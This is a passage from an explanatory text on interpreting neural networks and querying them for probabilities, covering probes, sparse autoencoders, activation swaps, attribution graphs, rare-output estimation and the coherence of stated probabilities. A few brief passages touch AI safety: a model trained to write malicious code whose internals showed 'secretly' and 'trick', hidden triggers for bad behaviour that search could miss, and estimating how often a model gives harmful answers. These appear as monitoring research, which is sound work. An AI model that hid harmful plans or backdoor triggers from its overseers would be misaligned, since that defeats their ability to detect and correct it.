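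*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. The network may still not use that property. If the lender's network receives group and income but its later layers ignore group, a probe on the first layer could identify an applicant's group perfectly, even though changing the group would never change a decision.

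A probe is a classifier that the researcher fits to labelled examples. If it gives a probability of 0.9 that an applicant is in group 1, this is the classifier's estimate, not a probability that the network itself assigns, although it can look like the answer to a query.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only properties that someone has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders look for recurring components without labels. They rely on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and using only a few at a time. The autoencoder approximates a vector of activations x as

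x ≈ z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + … + z_m·d_m,

where the directions d stay the same for all inputs and most of the amounts z are zero for any one input. Training minimizes the error of this approximation while keeping the number of active components low. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each component most and try to name it. They have found components for legal terminology and DNA sequences, for example.

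An accurate approximation does not prove that the autoencoder has found the directions the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations built from known directions. They generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 directions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder. When all the directions were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, which is more realistic, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

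Nobody knows the true directions in real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that kept some parts at or near their random starting values. The partly random versions scored lower on reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85), on how well the components could be described in words (0.87 against 0.90), and on predicting concepts from a few components (0.69 against 0.72). They scored slightly higher on making targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

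One of these baselines is only partly random, because training can move each direction as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stays at 0.8 or above. A direction can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to its starting point. In the 2,304 dimensions of the main model Korznikov and colleagues tested, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with a given feature, so the baseline can still learn a good deal. The results support their claim that the usual scores cannot certify an autoencoder, but do not prove that the trained components are meaningless.

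Autoencoders can also be evaluated on practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on autoencoder components for 113 classification tasks and compared them with five standard methods applied directly to the activations. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose the autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and including it among the options slightly lowered average performance. Including it did not help on average when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, such as sentences in another language, ordinary logistic regression generally did better than the autoencoder probes.

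The named components did help explain one of these failures. A probe for whether a sentence mentions a living room used eight components, one of which responded to mentions of living rooms and another to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant component improved performance on the changed sentences by 0.024, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. This experiment also shows the limits of the comparison, since Kantamneni and colleagues tested how well autoencoders detect labelled concepts, while one of the main reasons to use autoencoders is to find unlabelled ones.

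### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation by changing that representation partway through a run and letting the remaining layers compute the output. In activation patching, the new values usually come from a run on a different input. If the output changes as predicted, the representation had a causal effect on it.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which combines such interventions with a method for reading activations called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they compute how small changes in the activations affect the final layer at the same and later positions, then average the results over 1,000 texts to get one matrix. They apply this matrix to the layer's activations and convert the result into word scores as the model usually does. This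 produces a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model say, now or later. Each word also has its own direction in the space of activations.

In one example, the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. It answered 8. The word "spider" was not in the prompt or the answer, but it ranked highly in the lens at intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activations lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered 6.

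They repeated this on 50 similar prompts. The swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model seems to have used the unspoken concept before it computed the answer, because swapping the concept took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer. This makes it less likely that the concept swap worked only because the direction for "ant" already contained some of the direction for "6".

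Gurnee and colleagues also found a clear case of a model representing something without using it. They gave the model four kinds of task on passages in languages such as Spanish. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence. A probe for the language could have succeeded in every task without revealing this difference.

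In a test of 192 swaps across countries, months, animals and numbers, the interventions produced the expected answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that appeared only weakly in the lens. The lens covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary represents with a single token, usually a word or part of one, and some of its lists make no sense to a reader. Its scores reflect the model's tendency to say a word, so a high score for "spider" is not the probability that the animal is a spider. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but outsiders cannot repeat the main experiments on the Claude models because Anthropic does not publish their weights.

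### Attribution graphs

A swap tests one suspected step at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to map all the important steps behind a single output. Their method replaces part of the network with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder predicts the outputs of the layers that process each word position separately, using features that are mostly inactive at any one time.

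The largest replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts where the original predicted the wrong token or was more than 80% confident, so the figure might be higher on ordinary text.

To explain one output, researchers correct the replacement model for that prompt. They add its errors back as "error nodes" and hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values in the original model. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original. The input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, words in the prompt and error nodes, and these contributions form the edges of the attribution graph.

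In one example, the model had to complete an acronym for the made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already given. The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to the answer "DAG". A full graph can have millions of edges, so a program removes the least influential parts, which makes the graph smaller but less complete. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features instead of errors. For another acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a score of 0.70, while keeping 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87.

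Rudin's objection to explaining a black box with an imitation applies to these graphs. The corrected replacement model matches the original's output exactly, but it may compute that output differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore switched features off in the original model and compared the effects on other features with those the graphs predicted, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. When they changed activations in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

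In some cases the graphs miss the most important step. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to it, because the graph takes the attention patterns as given. For the same reason, the graphs don't show how a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question. When a request to write malware was typed in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Researchers from several organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have also published replications and extensions through Neuronpedia,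 a website for interpretability research.

### Beliefs and mechanisms

The table compares these methods with a query on a probabilistic circuit.

| Method | What it explains | Exact for the model? | Cost | Can a person check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic query | Belief | Yes, if the circuit has the required structure | One or two passes for a marginal or conditional | Yes, against data and expert knowledge, if the variables have clear meanings |
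| Gradient attribution | Behaviour around one input, but no internal steps | The gradient is exact; conclusions about larger changes may be wrong | One backward pass, or about 20 for Integrated Gradients | Yes, by changing the input and running the model again |
| Probe | Representation | No, it depends on the labels and the type of probe | Labelled examples and a small classifier for each property | Partly, with control tasks; these do not test whether the model uses the property |
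| Sparse autoencoder | Representation | No, it leaves part of the activations unexplained | About 12 hours on one large graphics processor for one layer of a small language model, plus naming the components | Partly, by reading examples; partly random versions score almost as well |
| Activation patching or swapping | One step of a mechanism | Yes for the altered run; the interpretation may be wrong | One run per change, often with many changes | Yes, by comparing outputs |
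| Attribution graph | Mechanism behind one output | The output matches exactly; the steps are approximate | Training up to 30 million features, then studying each graph | Partly, by testing individual links in the original model |

Exact queries cannot show how a model computes its answers, since the 8-edge and 18-edge loan circuits have different nodes but give the same answer to every query. These circuits are small enough that anyone can find the difference by looking at the graphs. A neural network's designer also knows each operation, but not what role it plays in, say, recognizing a spider, so even a partial explanation of the mechanism is valuable.

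Researchers accept approximation in the neural methods partly because the models do much more than estimate probabilities for a table. Some can write verse, which none of the circuits described so far can do. Gurnee and colleagues studied how one such model plans a rhyme. The first line ended in "night", and "fight" appeared in the lens before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

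But a lender who needs the approval rate for a group can get it from a probabilistic circuit without judging whether a probe or a graph is faithful. Either kind of model may be wrong about real applicants, but with a neural network, a mistaken explanation adds a second source of error. The checks described above can reduce that error but not rule it out.

The lens, unlike a query, can reveal concepts that nobody thought to ask about. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". Gurnee and colleagues think this could help people monitor models, but they do not claim it would catch every harmful plan. A model might carry out a well-practised behaviour without any related word appearing in the lens.

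## Asking a neural network for probabilities

Many neural networks, including language models, represent a whole joint distribution, so one could try to query them like a circuit. But each type of network can compute only a few kinds of probability exactly. For the rest, people have to estimate the probability, train the network to predict it, or ask a language model to state it in words.

### What each type of network answers exactly

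An autoregressive model predicts each item of a sequence from the items before it. Multiplying its predictions gives the probability of the whole sequence:

P(x_1, …, x_n) = P(x_1) · P(x_2 | x_1) · … · P(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1}).

Suppose such a model matched the loan table and predicted the variables in the order G, H, L. For the record 111, its three predictions would be 0.6, 0.6 and 0.847, with a product of 0.3048. The product of the first two is P(G=1, H=1) = 0.36, so the model can also compute the probability of the beginning of a sequence.

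Conditioning on a later item is much harder because the model has to sum over the unknown items before it. For P(G=1 | L=1), the sum is short because H has only two values, but a language model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. With five unknown tokens between the known start of a sentence and a known later word, the sum has 50,000^5 terms, or about 3 × 10^23. A computer that scored a billion sequences per second would need about 10 million years. A circuit avoids this by passing the sum down to its input nodes, which a neural network generally can't do.

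Changing the order only changes which probabilities are hard to compute. A model that predicted the variables in the order L, G, H would give P(G=1 | L=1) directly, but it would require summing over L to find P(H=1 | G=1), which the first model predicted directly.

Other neural generative models support even fewer exact queries. A variational autoencoder generates data from latent variables, and computing the probability of even one complete record means integrating over all the latent variables, so people use a lower bound. A normalizing flow turns random numbers from a simple distribution into data by reversible steps, which gives the exact density of a complete record but generally not of part of one. A diffusion model generates data by gradually removing noise, and usually provides only a bound or a numerical estimate of a complete record's density.

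All these models can generate samples, so one can always estimate a probability by counting. With 10,000 generated applicants, the estimated approval rate would have a standard error of about half a percentage point. To estimate a conditional probability, one throws away the samples that don't meet the condition. This works poorly if the condition is rare, because 10,000 samples will probably contain no case of something that happens once in a million.

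### The probability of a piece of text

A language model's probability for a complete sequence of tokens is exact, but it is not quite the probability of the text, because the same text can be split into tokens in many ways. For example, the vocabulary of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, allows "Tokens" to be split into "Tok" and "ens" or into "Tok", "en" and "s". Software normally uses one standard split and ignores the rest. The probability of the text itself is the sum of the probabilities of all the splits. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, calculated that their own abstract can be split in more than 10^267 ways.

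They prove that computing this sum is #P-hard and that finding the most likely split is NP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a string. For each variable, the string contains "abc", which the vocabulary allows to be split as either "a" and "bc", meaning true, or "ab" and "c", meaning false. The string then has one "d" for each clause, and the model gives that "d" a high probability only if the earlier splits make the clause true. Finding the most likely split therefore determines whether any assignment satisfies the formula, and computing the sum determines how many do.

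Finding the most likely split is hard because each prediction can depend on every earlier token. If it depended only on the previous one, the problem would be easy despite the number of splits, since Geh and colleagues can store all of them in a compact graph. The proof assumes that language models can represent any pattern of predictions, so the problem could be easier for a particular trained model.

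The standard split usually has nearly all the probability, as it does among the 52 splits of "Tokens" under Llama 2. For longer texts, Geh and colleagues estimated the total probability of all splits by sampling, and never found it meaningfully higher than the standard split's probability. But there are exceptions, such as "Hypnopaturist", where the standard split has only 0.04% of the word's probability and another has 99.5%.

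Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, found that ignoring the other ways to split a text into tokens changes its log-likelihood by at most 0.5% in most cases, though by more for text with long, complex words. This error is small enough for comparing models, but the resulting error in the probability itself can be large. If a text has a natural log-probability of −1,000, a 0.5% error changes its probability by a factor of about 150.

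Geh and colleagues also used sums over sampled splits to choose answers to multiple-choice questions, which improved accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, by up to 5.7 percentage points. But the gains appeared while the estimates were still far from converging, so they do not show that the exact probability of the text would be a better guide.

### Conditionals that fit no joint distribution

Some networks learn to estimate conditional probabilities directly. A program hides a random selection of items, and the network learns to predict them from the rest. Any-order autoregressive models and masked diffusion models work this way. After training, the network can predict any item from any others in a single run, so a lender could get P(G=1 | L=1) or P(L=1 | G=1) without summing over anything.

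But nothing guarantees that the answers come from the same joint distribution. Suppose a network trained on group and approval gives the probabilities in the last column.

| Question | Loan table | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, given group 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Approval, given not group 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Group 1, given approval | 0.766 | 0.70 |
| Group 1, given refusal | 0.371 | 0.45 |

Each answer looks plausible, but no joint distribution could produce all four. To see why, convert the probabilities into odds. In group 1 the odds of approval are 0.74 / 0.26 = 2.85, and outside it they are 0.34 / 0.66 = 0.515, so the odds ratio is 5.5. In any joint distribution, this ratio equals

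P(G=1, L=1) · P(G=0, L=0) / [P(G=1, L=0) · P(G=0, L=1)].

Swapping G and L leaves this expression unchanged, so the odds of being in group 1 must differ by the same factor between approved and refused applicants. They do in the loan table, but in the network's answers the odds are 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33 for approved applicants and 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82 for refused applicants, a ratio of only 2.9.

As a result, the probability of a record depends on the order of the questions. Suppose the network correctly gives 0.6 for group 1 and 0.58 for approval with no other information. If we start with group, the probability that an applicant is in group 1 and gets a loan is 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.444. If we start with approval, it is 0.58 × 0.70 = 0.406. Someone who treated both numbers as fair prices would pay 44.4p for a ticket worth £1 if the event happens, then sell it for 40.6p, losing 3.8p whatever the applicant's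 record. Peharz mentions this kind of guaranteed loss, known as a Dutch book, as a reason to require that an agent's bets follow some probability distribution.

A perfectly trained network would return the true conditional probabilities of the data, which are always compatible. With limited data and an imperfect network, the probabilities can conflict in many places. For n yes/no variables, the network gives n × 3^(n−1) probabilities, one for each variable under every combination of the others being yes, no or unknown. A joint distribution has only 2^n − 1 free parameters. With 20 variables, about 23 billion probabilities have to be consistent with a single distribution that has about a million parameters.

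Predicting the variables in a fixed order and multiplying the predictions restores a single joint distribution. But the network is then an ordinary autoregressive model again, and computing other conditionals from that joint distribution again requires long sums.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Some of the most important questions about a language model concern outputs that it almost never produces. A model that handles a billion requests will make a one-in-a-million mistake about 1,000 times. A circuit can compute a probability of one in a billion as easily as a probability of one half. Estimating such a small probability for a neural network by counting how often the output appears would take billions of samples.

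Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways of estimating small probabilities with fewer samples than simple counting needs. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as random strings of Spanish words. The methods had to estimate how often a model would rank a particular target token as the most likely next token. The researchers first ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each distribution to get reference probabilities, then selected targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs, so simple counting would almost always have returned zero.

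Two of their methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from an altered distribution that produces the target more often, then weight each input to correct for the change. An input made 1,000 times as common, for example, gets a weight of 1/1,000. The token-gradient method adjusts each position in the input separately, using gradients to find tokens that favour the target. The random-walk method changes one token at a time and can find tokens that produce the target only in combination.

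The other two methods run ordinary inputs and extrapolate from the model's internal numbers, so they do not need to find an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so it can combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other. This turns 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

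Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The last column of the table instead converts the average squared error of the logarithms into a typical factor by which estimates were wrong.

| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
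|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14 times |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12 times |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9 times |
| Token-gradient sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7 times |
| Random-walk sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5 times |

Even the best method was typically wrong by a factor of about five on the largest model, which had only four layers. The scores also overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. They did this because many estimates were exactly zero, which would have made the loss infinite. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice.

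Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, and a new method that reaches the rare event in stages. The method starts with many simulated activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, copies and slightly alters them, and repeats. If one in ten passes each stage and the target appears after seven stages, the estimate is 10^−7. On the same three models, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets, and quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate probabilities. The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one target to another.

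The best method depends on whether high or low estimates do more harm. When Parulekar and Liu penalized both about equally, their method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When they penalized low estimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might prefer that bias. The comparison is less certain for the rarest targets because their reference values are unreliable. A target with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of 48%.

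Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation, although sampling did better in their tests. They imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search would find an input that gives a particular code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Any search might likewise miss a well-hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) offers some support for this approach. Its method estimates average outputs without drawing samples and is substantially more efficient than random sampling, but only for wide networks that still have their random starting weights.

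Both studies of language models used inputs with independently chosen tokens and outputs of one token, while most worrying behaviour involves longer text. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues study complete answers to a fixed question. They modify a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then reweight the answers to estimate how often the original model would give them. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but regularly shift their sampling towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling, including on large recent models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

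### Probabilities stated in words

Most people who want a probability from a language model ask it for one. If the model replies "0.7", that number is part of the text it generated, not a marginal or conditional probability under the model's distribution over text. The model may also give inconsistent numbers to related questions.

Researchers can test for this without knowing the right answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists several conditions that forecasts must meet. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Two wordings of the same question must get the same probability. If one event implies another, the first cannot be more likely than the second. For any events A and B, P(A) + P(B) must equal P(A or B) + P(A and B).

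Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested language models with such identities and found that the models often broke them, making systematic errors like those people make. When the models were asked repeatedly about the same event, their answers varied most for events with middling probabilities, as people's do. This second similarity is weaker evidence, because answers between 0 and 1 can't vary much if their average is close to either end. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the errors resemble those predicted by a theory in which people judge probabilities from a few imagined samples.

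Another test examines how a model's predictions change as it sees more examples. Suppose a language model reads ten loan decisions, in an order that carries no information, and gives a probability of 0.6 that the next applicant will be approved. If it would raise this to 0.65 after an approval and lower it to 0.50 after a refusal, its expected next prediction is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.59. A Bayesian reasoner's would be exactly 0.6, because it cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower its estimate on average. This is called the martingale property. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) uses it to examine whether language models learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian reasoner would.

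### Coherence of models in 2026

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability, which connects the probability of an event X to the possible states z of something unknown:

P(X) = Σ_z P(z) · P(X | z).

In one example, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model reads how often each source has been right before. Separate prompts ask for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one newspaper is careful, the probability of closure if the newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure if it isn't. The correct answers are 0.307, 0.258, 0.114 and 0.374, respectively. They are consistent because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model's answers can be consistent in the same way even if they are all wrong.

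Potash measured, in log-odds, the gap between the direct answer and the answer computed from the parts. For probabilities near 50%, 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from gaps that persist across wordings. Potash calculated the persistent gap with a different method and fewer questions than the average gap, so the figures in this table are comparable only within a column.

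| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Variation with wording | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

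The two most coherent models had average gaps of less than 2 percentage points, so the incoherence that Zhu and Griffiths found is now small in at least some models on this kind of question. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several replies should help, while Gemini's contradictions tended to persist. The persistent gaps were clearly above zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, though GPT's was small. These gaps mostly differed from question to question, so a fixed correction would not remove them.

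Longer reasoning did not make the answers more coherent. DeepSeek used about 16,900 tokens of reasoning per answer and ranked third for coherence, while the top two models used 400 to 500. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, the wordings that led to more reasoning did not produce more coherent answers.

The models did best when they could calculate the answer. On the simpler puzzles that stated every number, every model's average gap was at most 0.055. The largest gaps appeared when the prompt described sources in words, such as "almost always correct", and the event required several claims to be true at once. On these prompts, Haiku's gap was 0.80 and GPT's was 0.16. Good results on the numerical puzzles are therefore mainly evidence that the models can apply the rules of probability to the numbers in a prompt. They are weaker evidence that a model has consistent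 beliefs when it has to supply the numbers itself.

Potash's study is a preprint by a single author. It compares the models on 95 items, and the persistent gaps are based on even fewer. The models did not all use the same reasoning setting, and models trained to be consistent could give different results. Potash's motivation was Scientist AI, a system proposed by the organization LawZero, which would train a predictor with a penalty for inconsistent probabilities.

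### Coherence, calibration and faithfulness

A coherent set of answers can still be wrong. Giving every applicant a 0.99 chance of approval and a 0.01 chance of refusal is coherent, but the lender approves only 58% of applicants. In Potash's data, GPT's average error against the truth was about four times its average gap. Some of that error arises because people and models attach different numbers to words such as "usually".

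In every model, however, larger gaps tended to go with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly because when two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. A user can therefore treat a large gap as a warning without knowing the right answer. This check doesn't work for a circuit, because its answers always agree with each other, even when it fits the world badly.

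Calibration is a different property from coherence. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time. Suppose a language model always gives 0.58 as the probability that a loan applicant will be approved. For the probability that an applicant will be refused, it uses their income and gives 0.228 for high earners and 0.612 for low earners. Each set of answers is calibrated, because 58% of all applicants are approved, while 22.8% of high earners and 61.2% of low earners are refused. But for a high earner, the probabilities of approval and refusal add up to 0.808 instead of 1, so the model is incoherent, which testing only one type of question would not reveal.

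Neither property shows whether the stated probability affects what the model does. Suppose a language model recommends whether to grant loans that earn the lender £100 if the customer repays and cost £400 if they don't. Lending is profitable on average if the probability of repayment is above 0.8. If the model states a probability of 0.9 but recommends refusal, then either its recommendation isn't based on that probability or it is based on something besides the lender's profit. Changing the two amounts and recording when the recommendation switches would reveal the probability implied by the model's choices, provided that those choices are based on maximizing expected profit.

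The coherence tests described above don't check for this kind of faithfulness, because they only compare a model's statements with each other. A model could learn to state probabilities that obey every rule of probability while its recommendations depend on something else, which is Lipton's worry about plausible but false explanations. If a lender instead decides by applying a threshold of 0.6 to a circuit's approval probability, that probability explains the decision because the rule used it.

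## Pairing a neural network with a tractable model

A language model cannot efficiently compute some probabilities, such as the chance that its text will go on to mention a particular word. To get these, people can fit a tractable model to the language model's output and query the tractable model instead. Another approach uses a neural network to recognize attributes, such as the shape and colour of a traffic sign, and a circuit to reason from them.

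### Steering text with a hidden Markov model

Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) used the first design in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* to make a language model include required words. Their system, GeLaTo, samples many texts from the language model and fits a hidden Markov model to them, in which each token depends on a hidden state and each hidden state depends only on the one before it. A hidden Markov model is a kind of circuit, so its marginals and conditionals can be computed exactly.

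Write α for the requirement. GeLaTo then picks each new token with a probability proportional to

P_LM(token | text so far) · P_HMM(α | text so far, token).

The first factor comes from the language model and keeps the text fluent. The second comes from the hidden Markov model and favours tokens that make the finished text likely to meet the requirement.

Suppose the lender's language model is writing a letter that must mention "income" within the two words after the next one. The hidden Markov model has two states, "reasons" and "other", and stays in the same state from one word to the next with probability 0.9. In "reasons", 10% of words are "income", and in "other" none are. With one word left, the probability that "income" appears is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from "reasons" and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 from "other". With two words left, it is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.09) + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.164 from "reasons"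 and, by the same calculation, 0.027 from "other". Each further word adds one such step, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Suppose the language model gives the next word "because" a probability of 0.2 and "and" 0.8. The hidden Markov model puts 90% on "reasons" after "because" and 10% after "and", so the probability of mentioning income is 0.150 after "because" and 0.041 after "and". Multiplying these by the language model's probabilities and rescaling raises the probability of "because" from 0.2 to 0.48.

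This formula would be exact if the two models agreed perfectly. They do not, so GeLaTo assumes that, given the text so far, meeting the requirement is independent of how fluent the text is. This assumption fails for language models already trained to include requested words, and for those GeLaTo uses a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities.

GeLaTo handled only required words. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, Ctrl-G, which accepts any requirement that a finite automaton can check. An automaton reads the text one token at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a few. To check for the phrase "gets cold", it needs three states: no match yet, "gets" just seen, and phrase found. Ctrl-G runs the same backward calculation over pairs of a hidden state and an automaton state.

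Toxicity and style have no such exact test. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) therefore uses a simple classifier to score text. The classifier gives each token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of all the tokens in a text. Because the score is a product, TRACE can compute its exact expected value over all continuations under the hidden Markov model.

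| System | Language model | Hidden states | Sampled texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeLaTo | GPT2-large | 4,096 | 8 million | All sentences contained the 3–5 required words |
| Ctrl-G | TULU2, 7 billion parameters | 32,768 | 5 million | 82% of passages inserted into stories met the phrase and length requirements and read well, against 14% for GPT-4 |
| TRACE | GPT2-large | 4,096 | 10 million | Prompts with a toxic text among 25 continuations fell from 25.4% to 2.6% |

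GeLaTo and Ctrl-G can guarantee that the text meets the requirement because they give zero probability to any token that would make the requirement impossible to meet. This guarantee does not depend on how well the hidden Markov model imitates the language model, though the quality of the text does. Zhang and colleagues compared Ctrl-G with a program that only blocks impossible tokens. When the sentence had to end in "in the park", that program added the phrase to an unrelated fragment, while Ctrl-G wrote about a man and a woman walking there.

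The comparison with GPT-4 is from 2024. GPT-4 received the requirements only as instructions, and newer models may follow instructions better. When there were no requirements, people rated GPT-4's continuations higher than Ctrl-G's (4.48 vs. 4.13 out of 5).

TRACE added only about 10% to generation time, and fitting a classifier for a new attribute took seconds. But Weng and colleagues used the same scoring service to train the toxicity classifier and to judge the results. A separate language model also rated the steered text as less toxic, which makes the reduction in toxicity more credible. Weng and colleagues also steered text towards the style of 76 characters, such as Abraham Lincoln and Thor, but they used the same classifier to steer the text and to grade it, so the high grades are weak evidence that the style matched.

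### What the stand-in shows about the original

A query on the hidden Markov model gives an exact answer about that model, but only an approximate one about the language model. If the hidden Markov model gives a probability of 5% that a letter will mention income, the language model's own probability could be 2% or 10%. Rudin's objection to explaining a black box with an imitation applies here in full. The error matters less for steering, because the language model still supplies the words and a slightly wrong weight only makes the text a little worse. It matters more to someone who wants to know what the language model would do, because the error is then in the answer itself.

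TRACE has a second stand-in, a classifier that imitates a more capable judge of toxicity. This classifier, a product of token weights, scored 0.386 on a measure of error, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. A product of weights cannot distinguish an insult from a sentence that quotes the insult to condemn it.

The tractable model also doesn't show how the language model works inside, since its hidden states need not match anything in the network. Zhang and colleagues call their hidden Markov model a "white-box approximation", but it has about 2 billion parameters, which is too many for a person to read, even though they can query the model.

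Hidden Markov models are particularly weak at using context. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave such a model an unfinished sentence about firing someone, ending in "after just one". The model's prediction for the next word hardly changed whether the person was a coach or an employee, although "season" and "game" should be much more likely for a coach.

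They also prove a limit on how much context such a model can use. The hidden state is the only link between past and future, so the mutual information between them is at most the logarithm of the number of states. With 4,096 states the limit is 12 bits, less than the 15.6 bits needed to identify one token from a vocabulary of 50,000. Using 32,768 states raises the limit by only 3 bits but makes the table of transitions between states 64 times as large.

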